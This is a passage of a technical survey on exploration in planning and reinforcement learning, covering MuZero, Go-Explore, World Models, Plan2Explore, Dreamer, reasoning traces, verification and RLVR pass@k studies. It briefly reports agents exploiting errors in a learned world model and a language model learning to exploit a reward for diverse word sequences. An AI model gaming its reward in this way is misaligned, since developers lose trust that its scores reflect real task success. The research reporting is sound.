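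Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training against a population of varied opponents, which might produce positions that self-play misses. Tseng et al. also want methods that find attacks with less computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

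## What happens when the planner has to learn its model of the world?

KataGo misjudged rings of stones even though its search applied the exact rules of Go. Outside board games, a planner seldom has exact rules. A robot or a program that plays a video game from the screen has to learn what its actions do from experience, which covers only what it has tried. The model it learns may therefore omit a strategy it has never carried out, which would keep the planner from finding that strategy.

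### MuZero's three functions

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the game rules AlphaZero used with a three-part neural network.

1. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a block of numbers called the hidden state, s₀.
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
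3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

The search works much like AlphaZero's, but uses the learned model g in place of the game's rules. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, where there are at most 18 actions. The agent then samples an action according to the visit counts and plays it in the real game.

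To train the network, the program picks a moment t in a recorded game and feeds the dynamics function the five actions that the agent actually took next. It compares the predictions at each step with the record and adjusts all three functions together to reduce

Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + a small penalty on large parameters

The sum runs over the starting moment and the five steps after it, and each l measures the error of one prediction. The reward r should match the real reward u, and the prior p should match π, the share of visits that each action received in the search. The value v should match z, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, z is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that followed them.

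This loss trains MuZero's hidden state only to lead to the right rewards, values and policies, so the network doesn't have to predict the next screen. The hidden state can leave out the scenery, and it need not correspond to the real state of the game in any other way. Earlier systems that learned a model often did predict the next screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation, and that a network that has to reproduce a whole picture uses most of its capacity on details that may not matter for the score. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real environment.

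In Go, this was enough to play slightly better than AlphaZero. MuZero was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it still matched a search that used the real rules when searches lasted up to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human level, and it beat R2D2, the best previous agent without a model, in 42 of them. But longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari.

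One of MuZero's design choices suggests a problem with exploration. AlphaZero uses the game's rules to exclude illegal moves throughout the search tree, but MuZero checks legality only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. This is harmless for illegal moves, but legal moves that the agent has never played are also missing from those games, so the dynamics function has not been trained to predict what follows them.

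### What each use of the search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues found that deeper search helped MuZero about as much when it computed training targets as when it chose actions during training. They also tested the two uses together and whether searching after training helped. Their eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small version of Pacman with varying mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go, and three tasks controlling simulated bodies.

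| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit had therefore reached the policy by the end of training. Search after training added little on most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Better training targets mattered most in Go, Sokoban and one of the control tasks. In the other five tasks, the larger gain came from letting the search choose actions. This is a form of exploration, since it led the agent to different states and more useful experience.

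When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the agents still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can build up a longer strategy by using stored values, as the background planner did in the twenty-step task. This works only once those values reflect a reward.

They also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search are just enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. The agent did substantially worse than one that followed the policy without any search. It failed in the same way when the search used the real game instead of the learned model, so errors in the dynamics function were not the cause. The value function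 was unreliable for states that follow from actions the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search evaluates those states because it tries every action.

More planning did not make up for a lack of experience either. Hamrick and colleagues trained Pacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning in the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. With a perfect simulator the gains were somewhat larger, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

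### Where the learned model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the errors of the model itself. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They had the model predict the total reward of a sequence of actions starting from states the agent normally reaches, then carried out the same sequence in the real environment and compared the totals.

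For the agent's own policy, predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps. He and colleagues then took every sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four in the other two, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Errors were larger for less likely sequences on all three tasks and at every stage of training that they examined.

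He and colleagues also used a model from early in training to evaluate the policy the same agent had learned later. In the pole and landing tasks, the errors were large, and the early model did not assign the better policy a higher value. A deeper search in that model would therefore not have found the policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where they looked only five steps ahead.

They also ran the search without its prior, treating all actions as equally promising. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did far worse than the same search using the real environment as its model. With the prior restored, planning in the learned model improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than planning in the real environment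 did. In Breakout, it never outperformed the policy alone.

In AlphaZero, the prior saves time by directing the search towards good moves. He et al. conclude that in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They confirmed this for the pole task, where a search guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and made smaller prediction errors. This hinders an agent that needs a new strategy, because the model's predictions are worst for the unlikely actions that might begin one. By steering the search away from errors, the prior also steers it away from those actions.

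All three tasks are small and give frequent feedback, and the results don't cover models trained with other losses. He et al. suggest that a model which also predicts observations might generalise better when data are scarce. Hamrick et al. had earlier trained MuZero to predict observations too and found the model slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of their results stayed the same.

### How the exploration limit returns

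In the twenty-step task with dead ends, a model learned from random attempts would almost certainly not include the final reward. Out of a million such attempts, about one completes the first ten steps, and every recorded reward is zero.

A network trained on this record can eliminate its reward and value errors by predicting zero everywhere. If all values are equal, MuZero's search distributes its visits in proportion to the prior, so the training target equals the prior and the policy does not improve. More simulations would not help, since they would return the same zeros. Policy-gradient training has the same problem when every attempt in a group is wrong.

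Not predicting observations makes this problem worse for MuZero. In the agent's experience, right and wrong actions both earn zero reward, immediately and later, so MuZero's loss does not require the hidden state to encode which actions end the attempt. A model that predicted observations would encode this. It still could not predict the final reward, but the agent could use it to return to the furthest point it had reached and try something new there.

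A learned model can sometimes predict situations that aren't in its data. If every door in a game opens with a key, a network trained on ten doors may correctly predict that a key will open an eleventh. A planner could then combine familiar steps into a sequence the agent has never performed. However, the model can't be relied on to predict steps or rewards that are unlike anything in its data.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

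Two Atari games test this directly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and collects keys and treasure. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reports that a player has to carry out hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Pitfall is harder, with 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms and many small penalties. An agent trained on these penalties typically learns to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

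MuZero scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall after 20 billion frames of experience per game. The average human scores 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,464 on Pitfall. MuZero's zeros appear in the detailed tables of Schrittwieser and colleagues but can't be seen from its impressive median scores. In a second test, which started each game from a position taken from expert human play, MuZero averaged 57 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play scored 25, and −801 on Pitfall, where random play scored −349.

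Two agents that do no planning, Ape-X and R2D2, did better than MuZero on Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 2,500 and 2,061. They differ from it in many ways, including how they explore, so the gap does not show that planning hurt MuZero's score. MuZero beat both of them on Private Eye, another game with rare rewards, scoring 15,300 to R2D2's 5,323, though people average almost 70,000. Planning in a learned model evidently did not solve the exploration problem, and on some games it gave no advantage.

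Ecoffet and colleagues note that UCT, the older form of tree search, also scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, even when it plans inside the game emulator, which is a perfect model. There are too many possible futures, and the nearest reward is too far away for the search to reach. UCT has no trained network to guide it, but a network trained without rewards would offer little guidance. A learned model adds another problem, because the reward may be missing from it.

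### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, developed by Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber, solved both games without looking ahead. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. It repeatedly chooses a situation from the archive, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new situations it reaches to the archive.

There are far too many distinct frames to store, so the program groups similar ones into cells. The first version shrank each frame to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey and put frames that then looked identical in the same cell. If the program finds a shorter or better-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old route.

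Ecoffet and colleagues designed the loop to fix two faults in agents that explore for a novelty bonus. The first, detachment, occurs because the bonus for a place shrinks with every visit, so an agent that leaves a promising area half explored may find no bonus left on the way back to it. The second, derailment, occurs because most agents add random actions to everything they do, including the return journey. An agent that must repeat 300 exact actions, with a 1 per cent chance of error on each, gets back only about once in twenty tries. Go-Explore adds random actions only after it has returned.

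In the twenty-step task with dead ends, a program of this kind would need about 80 tries if it always returned to the furthest state in its archive, because each new step takes four random guesses on average. If it chose among its stored states at random, it would need at most about 840. But in the branching version, every wrong action also leads to a new state, so the archive would fill with trillions of states that look equally worth exploring.

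Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested several versions of Go-Explore in *First return, then explore*. The simplest returns to a cell by restoring a saved emulator state. It finds a fixed sequence of actions that works only if nothing varies, so a second phase trains a network to imitate the best sequences while the game responds with some randomness. Another version trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by playing the game instead of restoring a saved state.

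| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| MuZero | 0 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge, no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The scores are not strictly comparable. Go-Explore's final tests were harder than MuZero's because they included random disturbances during play, but Go-Explore had the advantage of restoring saved states during training. Game knowledge means that cells recorded the character's room and position, and for Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys, which is a strong hint about what counts as progress. The version without this knowledge still scored about nine times the human average on Montezuma's Revenge.

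A simulated robot arm provided a cleaner comparison. It had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only when the object was there. The policy-gradient method PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a bonus for visiting rarely visited cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none in that many frames, because it never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with a fiftieth as many frames. After the imitation phase, the arm succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

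Go-Explore could restore saved states, a form of access that planners normally have. It used this access to remember states and return to them, not to calculate the value of future actions. The version without restoring shows that an agent can also succeed without this access. Systematic exploration succeeded on these games where planning in a learned model had not.

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

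A planner overlooks a good strategy when its model is missing the reward for it. The model can also predict rewards that do not exist, and the planner tends to choose plans that lead to them. Suppose that 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.82. The more plans the search compares, the larger this overestimate is likely to be.

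In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from a network that compresses each screen, a second network that predicts the next compressed screen, and a small controller that chooses the actions. For a car-racing game, they trained the first two networks on 10,000 drives with random actions, then trained the controller, which had 867 parameters, in the real game. The agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to count as solving the game.

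For a second game, based on the shooter Doom, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of more than 750 counts as solving the game. The prediction network gives a range of possible next screens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is.

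At a temperature of 0.1, the model's predictions became almost fixed, and its monsters never fired, whatever the player did. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that controllers trained in this model usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100 there. In the real game they did worse than random play, because they had learned a policy suited to a world without fireballs.

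Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by raising the temperature, which makes the model more random. A more random model is less realistic, but a controller can't rely on any particular flaw in it, because the flaw doesn't appear every time. At a suitable temperature, an agent trained only in the model solved the real game. Too much randomness, however, makes the model's world too hard to learn in.

Agents that keep playing in the real environment, as MuZero does in training, can also correct a model that overrates a plan, because they try the plan and get less reward than predicted. Errors persist longer when the model underrates a plan, because the agent avoids it and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Continued training therefore tends to remove strategies that work only in the model sooner than it reveals real ones that the agent has missed.

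### Planning towards uncertainty

A planner can also seek out the gaps in its model. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that uses its learned model to plan actions leading to situations where the model's predictions are least certain. It trains several small networks on the same experience to predict the next state. Their predictions differ more where the agent has less data, and the agent uses the size of the disagreement as its reward.

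Disagreement has an advantage over prediction error as a reward. Suppose a game contains a screen of random static. No network can predict the static, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors might watch it forever. But with enough data, all the networks arrive at the same average prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero and an agent rewarded for disagreement gains nothing by watching.

An agent usually receives an exploration bonus only after reaching a new state, and by the time training has reinforced the behaviour that led there, the state is less new. Plan2Explore instead estimates a state's novelty before the agent reaches it. In the twenty-step task, its networks would agree about the steps the agent has mastered and disagree about the untried actions at the furthest state. The planner would repeat the known steps and then try one of those actions, much as Go-Explore returns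 to a stored cell. It would need no more failures than the agent with a table of untried actions, provided that the networks' disagreement correctly identified those actions. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the agent would not investigate.

Plan2Explore explored 20 simulated control tasks from images, without receiving any rewards. The agent then attempted specific tasks, either immediately or after a little more training, and its developers report better results than earlier methods of this kind. These tasks require skilled movement more than a long series of exact choices, so the results are weaker evidence about problems like Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) still uses this approach, with a curiosity signal from a robot's world model guiding the robot to collect useful images for training its vision system.

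Plan2Explore's lookahead contributes to discovery only because it plans towards uncertainty, which can guide the agent from the beginning. MuZero plans towards the reward that its model predicts, so its planning gives no guidance where the model predicts none.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground. The Dreamer systems learn a model of the game and train their policy mostly on sequences of events that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations. DreamerV3 used the same settings for this as for more than 150 other tasks.

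DreamerV3 had to obtain a diamond in the real game before it could learn that diamonds earn a reward, so the model alone can't account for the first one without successful exploration. The model probably helped by making better use of rare successes. Once the agent had made a pickaxe a few times, for instance, the policy could practise the steps in the model until it made one regularly, and then explore from there with better tools. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 still solves the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that DreamerV3's model may not retain information for long enough.

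Dreamer 4, the system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned its world model and an initial policy from recordings of paid human players, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. In the tests, a series of prompts guided the agent through intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds. The agent therefore relied on exploration that human players had already done and on prompts that divided the long strategy into shorter ones.

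Dreamer 4's main advance was a more accurate world model. The developers compared models by having a person play inside them and attempt tasks such as building a three-by-three wall of blocks. Earlier Minecraft models changed the item in the player's hand or invented structures the player had never built, and a policy trained in such a model could learn to depend on these errors. Dreamer 4's model correctly simulated a wide range of the game's objects and mechanics, which makes it far better for practising a strategy whose steps people have already demonstrated.

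## How does reasoning before acting change what a language model can find?

A language model gets the kind of knowledge from text that Dreamer 4 got from recordings of people. A model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers or acts can use that knowledge to plan. It can describe a possible step, predict the result and drop the step if the result looks bad.

### A search written out as text

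In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. A trace might begin with 30 + 4 = 34, then return to the original numbers because 25 and 3 can't turn 34 into 32. It might then work back from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8, and 30 − 25 + 3 does.

In this short trace, the model proposes a step, checks it, backtracks and sets a subgoal. In AlphaZero, a separate program stores the tree and picks the branch to explore next. A language model has only the text written so far, and its choice of the next words also determines whether it goes deeper, checks a step or turns back. Failed branches stay in the text, where they can help or mislead the model in later attempts.

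In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch on written-out searches by simple solving programs, including the mistakes and dead ends. Its search accuracy was 25 per cent higher than that of models trained only on the best path to each solution. With further training, such models went somewhat beyond the examples they had learned from, solving 36 per cent of the problems that had remained unsolved, including some that none of the solving programs could solve.

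### How a trace makes a rare action likely

The probability that a model takes action a in situation s is a sum over all the traces z that it might write first:

P(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) × P(a | s, z)

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, treats the traces as latent variables, intermediate quantities that help to determine the answer.

Suppose a model has to speed up a slow program, and the best fix is to keep a file in memory instead of rereading it on every pass. Without reasoning, the model chooses this fix 0.2 per cent of the time. When it reasons first, 10 per cent of its reasoning traces mention the repeated reading, and after those it chooses the fix 80 per cent of the time. After the other traces, it still chooses the fix 0.2 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 8 per cent, which is about forty times the rate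 without reasoning.

Reasoning before answering raises the chance that a group of eight answers contains the remedy from 1.6 per cent to about 50 per cent, so GRPO gets a useful training signal far more often. The update also reinforces the reasoning trace that led to the remedy, so the model may then look for repeated work in other programs too.

Reasoning before acting lets a language model explore ideas as well as actions, but it still samples its reasoning traces from a policy. If the solution to a problem depends on a particular file and almost no trace mentions that file, the model will rarely find the solution. AlphaZero gives neglected moves an exploration bonus that grows until the search tries them, but no similar rule makes a language model write down a neglected thought.

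### Five steps, with and without checks

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each step of a five-step task correctly, it gets all five right with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent. If it can check only complete attempts, ten attempts use 50 guesses and have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a success.

If the model can instead check each guess immediately and make up to ten guesses at each step, it finds the right step with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3 per cent, and all five steps with probability 0.893⁵, or about 57 per cent. This takes at most the same 50 guesses. To do as well with complete attempts, the model would need about 2,600 of them, or 13,000 guesses.

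The model guesses no better than before, so the whole gain comes from the checks and depends on how reliable they are. In the table, we assume that the check accepts every right step and some wrong ones, and that accepting any wrong step ruins the attempt.

| Wrong steps that the check accepts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| All | 0.03% |

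Making more guesses per step does little to help when the check accepts wrong steps. If it accepts 10 per cent of them, success can never exceed 19 per cent, unless a check at the end detects the failure and the model starts again. More guesses help much more when the check rejects right steps. With ten guesses per step, a check that rejects half of the right steps and all of the wrong ones lowers success from 57 to 12 per cent, but with 50 guesses success rises to 97 per cent.

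### One network in three roles

A language model that reasons without tools serves as the prior, the world model and the evaluator, whereas AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model. A single gap in the language model's knowledge can lead it to propose a wrong step, mispredict the consequences and rate the result as correct.

The table above treats each check as independent. Suppose instead that at each of the five steps the model has a 20 per cent chance of having a misconception that makes it accept a wrong step every time. Even if its checks are otherwise perfect, success cannot exceed 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, however often it guesses. KataGo's search had a similar problem with rings of stones. Running code or using a calculator helps because the errors of these tools do not come from the model.

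Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often further reasoning changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on mathematical problems and located every point where a trace reached a possible answer. Over 90 per cent of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

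These figures may be low because the models' checks make the same errors as their guesses, but there are other explanations. Many first answers were right and needed no correction. The count also leaves out any checking and backtracking before the first answer, and on the harder problems more of the trace came before that answer.

### Finding the first mistake

A model that detects a failure only at the end of an attempt can still learn from it by identifying where the attempt went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a model that writes one attempt after another in the same trace. After each failure, the model marks one step as wrong, which multiplies that step's weight relative to the alternatives by e^(−η), where η is a constant.

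Suppose a tempting wrong step has a probability of 99.9 per cent and the right one 0.1 per cent. A model making independent attempts would need about 1,000 on average to choose the right step once. If η is 1, seven marks against the wrong step raise the right one's probability above 50 per cent.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model identifies the first wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options at each step, whereas it can need exponentially many if its attempts are independent. But if the model marks mistakes only in the second half of an attempt, it gains almost nothing. In a task of n steps, it can then fail 2^(n/2) times, or about a million times for 40 steps, without becoming any more likely to get the first step right. This is because marking a late mistake rules out only the few continuations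 that follow it, a much smaller part of the search than marking an early one would rule out.

The proof requires that every right step have some minimum probability under the base model and that the model never resume from a step it has marked as wrong. Real models do resume from such steps, and Wolf and colleagues found that these loops accounted for many unsuccessful traces. They also estimated a small reasoning model's chance of success at intervals along its traces on competition problems. In traces that ended in a right answer, most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal.

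### Small errors in long answers

Even a slightly biased check can distort a long answer. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a program writes strings from the letters a, b and c, and every string without a c should be equally likely. A scorer guides each choice of letter but overrates any partial string that ends in a. If it does so by 10 per cent, each letter is an a 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 240 extra a's, when chance variation is only about 50. The strings still contain no c's, but almost none of them has a typical mix of a's and b's.

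The proposed remedy, VGB, adds random backtracking. At each step, the program either adds a letter or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The program enters an overrated partial string more often but also backs out of it more often, and the two effects cancel out. If the final check is exact and the errors in the scores stay within a fixed ratio, the finished strings have the right distribution. The number of moves needed grows no faster than about the cube of the string's length.

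Backtracking can even use a check that comes one step late, too late to help choose a step, because it can undo the step if the check shows it was bad. In experiments with bracket sequences and short Python tests, VGB matched the desired distribution better than simpler methods on most measures, but usually used more computation. VGB is a separate program that controls the model's output, so these results don't show that a model backtracks equally well on its own.

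### Coverage of answers and of steps

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, develop a theory of how much exploration depends on the base model. They look for a policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the base model, the KL term penalises distance from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If π* is the best such policy, the coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any answer y to any question x:

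C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a high-scoring one turns up by chance, so low coverage means a large C. If β is small, C is close to 5⁵, or 3,125, in the five-step task.

Scoring an answer may require a person or a slow program, so Foster and colleagues keep separate counts of the answers a method draws and the answers it scores. Deliberate exploration can keep the number of scored answers low even when C is enormous. But they prove that, in the worst case, a method that scores only a small fraction of all possible answers must draw about C answers.

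The proof uses a problem with a single good answer hidden among many. An algorithm can try different parameters until it finds a policy that makes the good answer likely, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If it doesn't do this, it has to sample from the base model until the answer appears.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches this bound in its dependence on C. It draws many answers from the base model but requests scores only for those that differ enough from the answers it has already scored. It uses these scores to estimate the rewards of other answers. It then draws again from the base model and keeps each answer with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates for unfamiliar kinds of answer. Foster and colleagues call this inference-time exploration because the extra computation goes into drawing and selecting answers.

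Many training methods change the loss function so that the trained policy tries new answers, and they score only answers drawn from such policies. Foster and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no method restricted in this way can always keep both the number of answers scored and the computing time manageable. In the hard cases, each available policy puts almost all its probability on a useless answer unless its parameters come close to solving a difficult logical puzzle. SpannerSampling can avoid the puzzle because it filters the base model's answers, which lets it explore with distributions that none of those policies can produce.

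A method that can restart from any partial answer may need much less computation. The relevant coefficient is then the largest ratio for a single next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than for a whole answer. If each step of the five-step task is one token, this coefficient is 5 instead of 3,125. For an answer of H tokens, it can be 2 while C is 2ᴴ. The step-by-step version of SpannerSampling learns the last token first and works back to the start, as the planner did in the twenty-step task. The computation it needs grows only polynomially with the token-level coefficient and the length of the answer.

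These algorithms work only for linear softmax policies, which multiply the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. This is like training only the last layer of a network. The theory also assumes that the best policy has this form. The step-by-step result further assumes that the best policy's distribution over each next token has this form, which does not follow from the first assumption. The algorithms need to be able to sample answers, or next tokens after any partial answer, with access to the features of each sample.

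SpannerSampling draws many separate samples, and the theory does not show that a model does the equivalent within one trace. But reasoning can change the coverage that such a program starts with. If a model's traces include reliable checks that raise its success on the five-step task from 0.03 per cent to 57 per cent, the program needs fewer than two draws on average to find a right answer.

### Which habits matter

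Training can strengthen a model's habit of checking and backtracking only if the model already has that habit. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30. The researchers counted four habits in the models' text: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Qwen showed all four more often before training, and its improvement coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking.

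To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on example traces that displayed these habits before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. When the example traces were empty, or were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholders, Llama scored about 30 to 35 per cent, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

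The result with wrong answers is strong evidence that reinforcement learning depended more on the model already having these search habits than on its having seen right answers. The evidence comes from small models and a game where checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic, so the habits may help less where checking is hard. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced the other two.

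*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Countdown with multiplying long numbers, a task on which the same Llama model rarely checked its work well. On Countdown, training lengthened the model's traces, and accuracy kept rising when the model could write 8 to 16 times as much text as in training. On multiplication, 16 times as much text raised accuracy by at most 2 per cent. After the model had learned from traces that included checks of intermediate products, longer traces helped on multiplication too.

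They explain the contrast with a simple model. If each guess fails with probability p, k independent guesses all fail with probability pᵏ, so a larger k helps when the language model can identify a correct guess. If it can't, a larger k is of little use, and only a better first guess helps.

Models also learn from wrong answers in this training. Setlur and colleagues found that lowering the probability of failed traces shifted probability towards longer traces with more attempts and checks. When they removed the updates from failed traces, the model's word choice became less varied and it tried fewer distinct equations. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong still contributes nothing to training. Whether such training takes a model beyond what its base model could already do is a separate question.

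### Training models to search for longer

A language model is unlikely to generate a long search. If it has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping after each token, it reaches 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the "Shallow Exploration Trap" in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*. Their training method penalises repetition, as well as wrong answers with reasoning traces shorter than a target length, which is set above the original length of the model's traces. Average scores rose by 4.4 per cent on the types of task used in training and by 2.7 per cent on others.

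A longer reasoning trace does not guarantee a better search, however. Wang and colleagues measured how widely a trace explored by counting its distinct short word sequences, but when they rewarded that count, the model learned to exploit it. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) instead uses self-backtracking, which trains models on partly correct solutions to recognise when and where to go back, without a separate reward model. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that a model trained on one hand-made search procedure learned its inefficiencies and wrote long but ineffective traces. Training on a mixture of search strategies improved its results.

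## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning reach solutions the base model could not?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually makes a language model much more accurate. The gain can come from solutions discovered during training, or from more reliably producing solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. These two sources are hard to tell apart because a language model has already learned from text before RLVR begins. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from random parameters, so all of its chess ability came from its training.

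Researchers test whether reinforcement learning reaches new solutions by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each question and comparing pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the trained model solves questions that the base model misses hundreds of times in a row, training has probably extended what the model can solve. If the base model catches up as k grows, training has mostly raised the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce.

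### How the curves can cross

Suppose a test has two questions. The base model answers one correctly 20 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.02 per cent. A question with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a model's score is its average pass@k over the two questions.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
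|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 52% |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets nine attempts. Training can make the second question harder for the model because it uses the same parameters to answer both questions.

The trained model could still solve the second question, but it would need about 5,000 attempts on average. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Saying that a model "could not" reach a solution therefore always means that it reaches it too rarely for it to appear in the attempts allowed. After 8,192 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

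### When a right answer is only a guess

A model can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and the chance of this grows with k, the number of attempts. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024, and would almost certainly do so in 8,192. Language models do not spread their guesses evenly, but the more varied a model's wrong answers are, the more often one of them will be right by luck. Reinforcement learning tends to make final answers less varied, so the base model probably gets more right answers by luck in these comparisons.

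In the most cited study of the question, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On school-level problems that each model solved at least once but less than 5 per cent of the time, the base model had written at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On hard AIME questions, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. They also tested programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test by accident.

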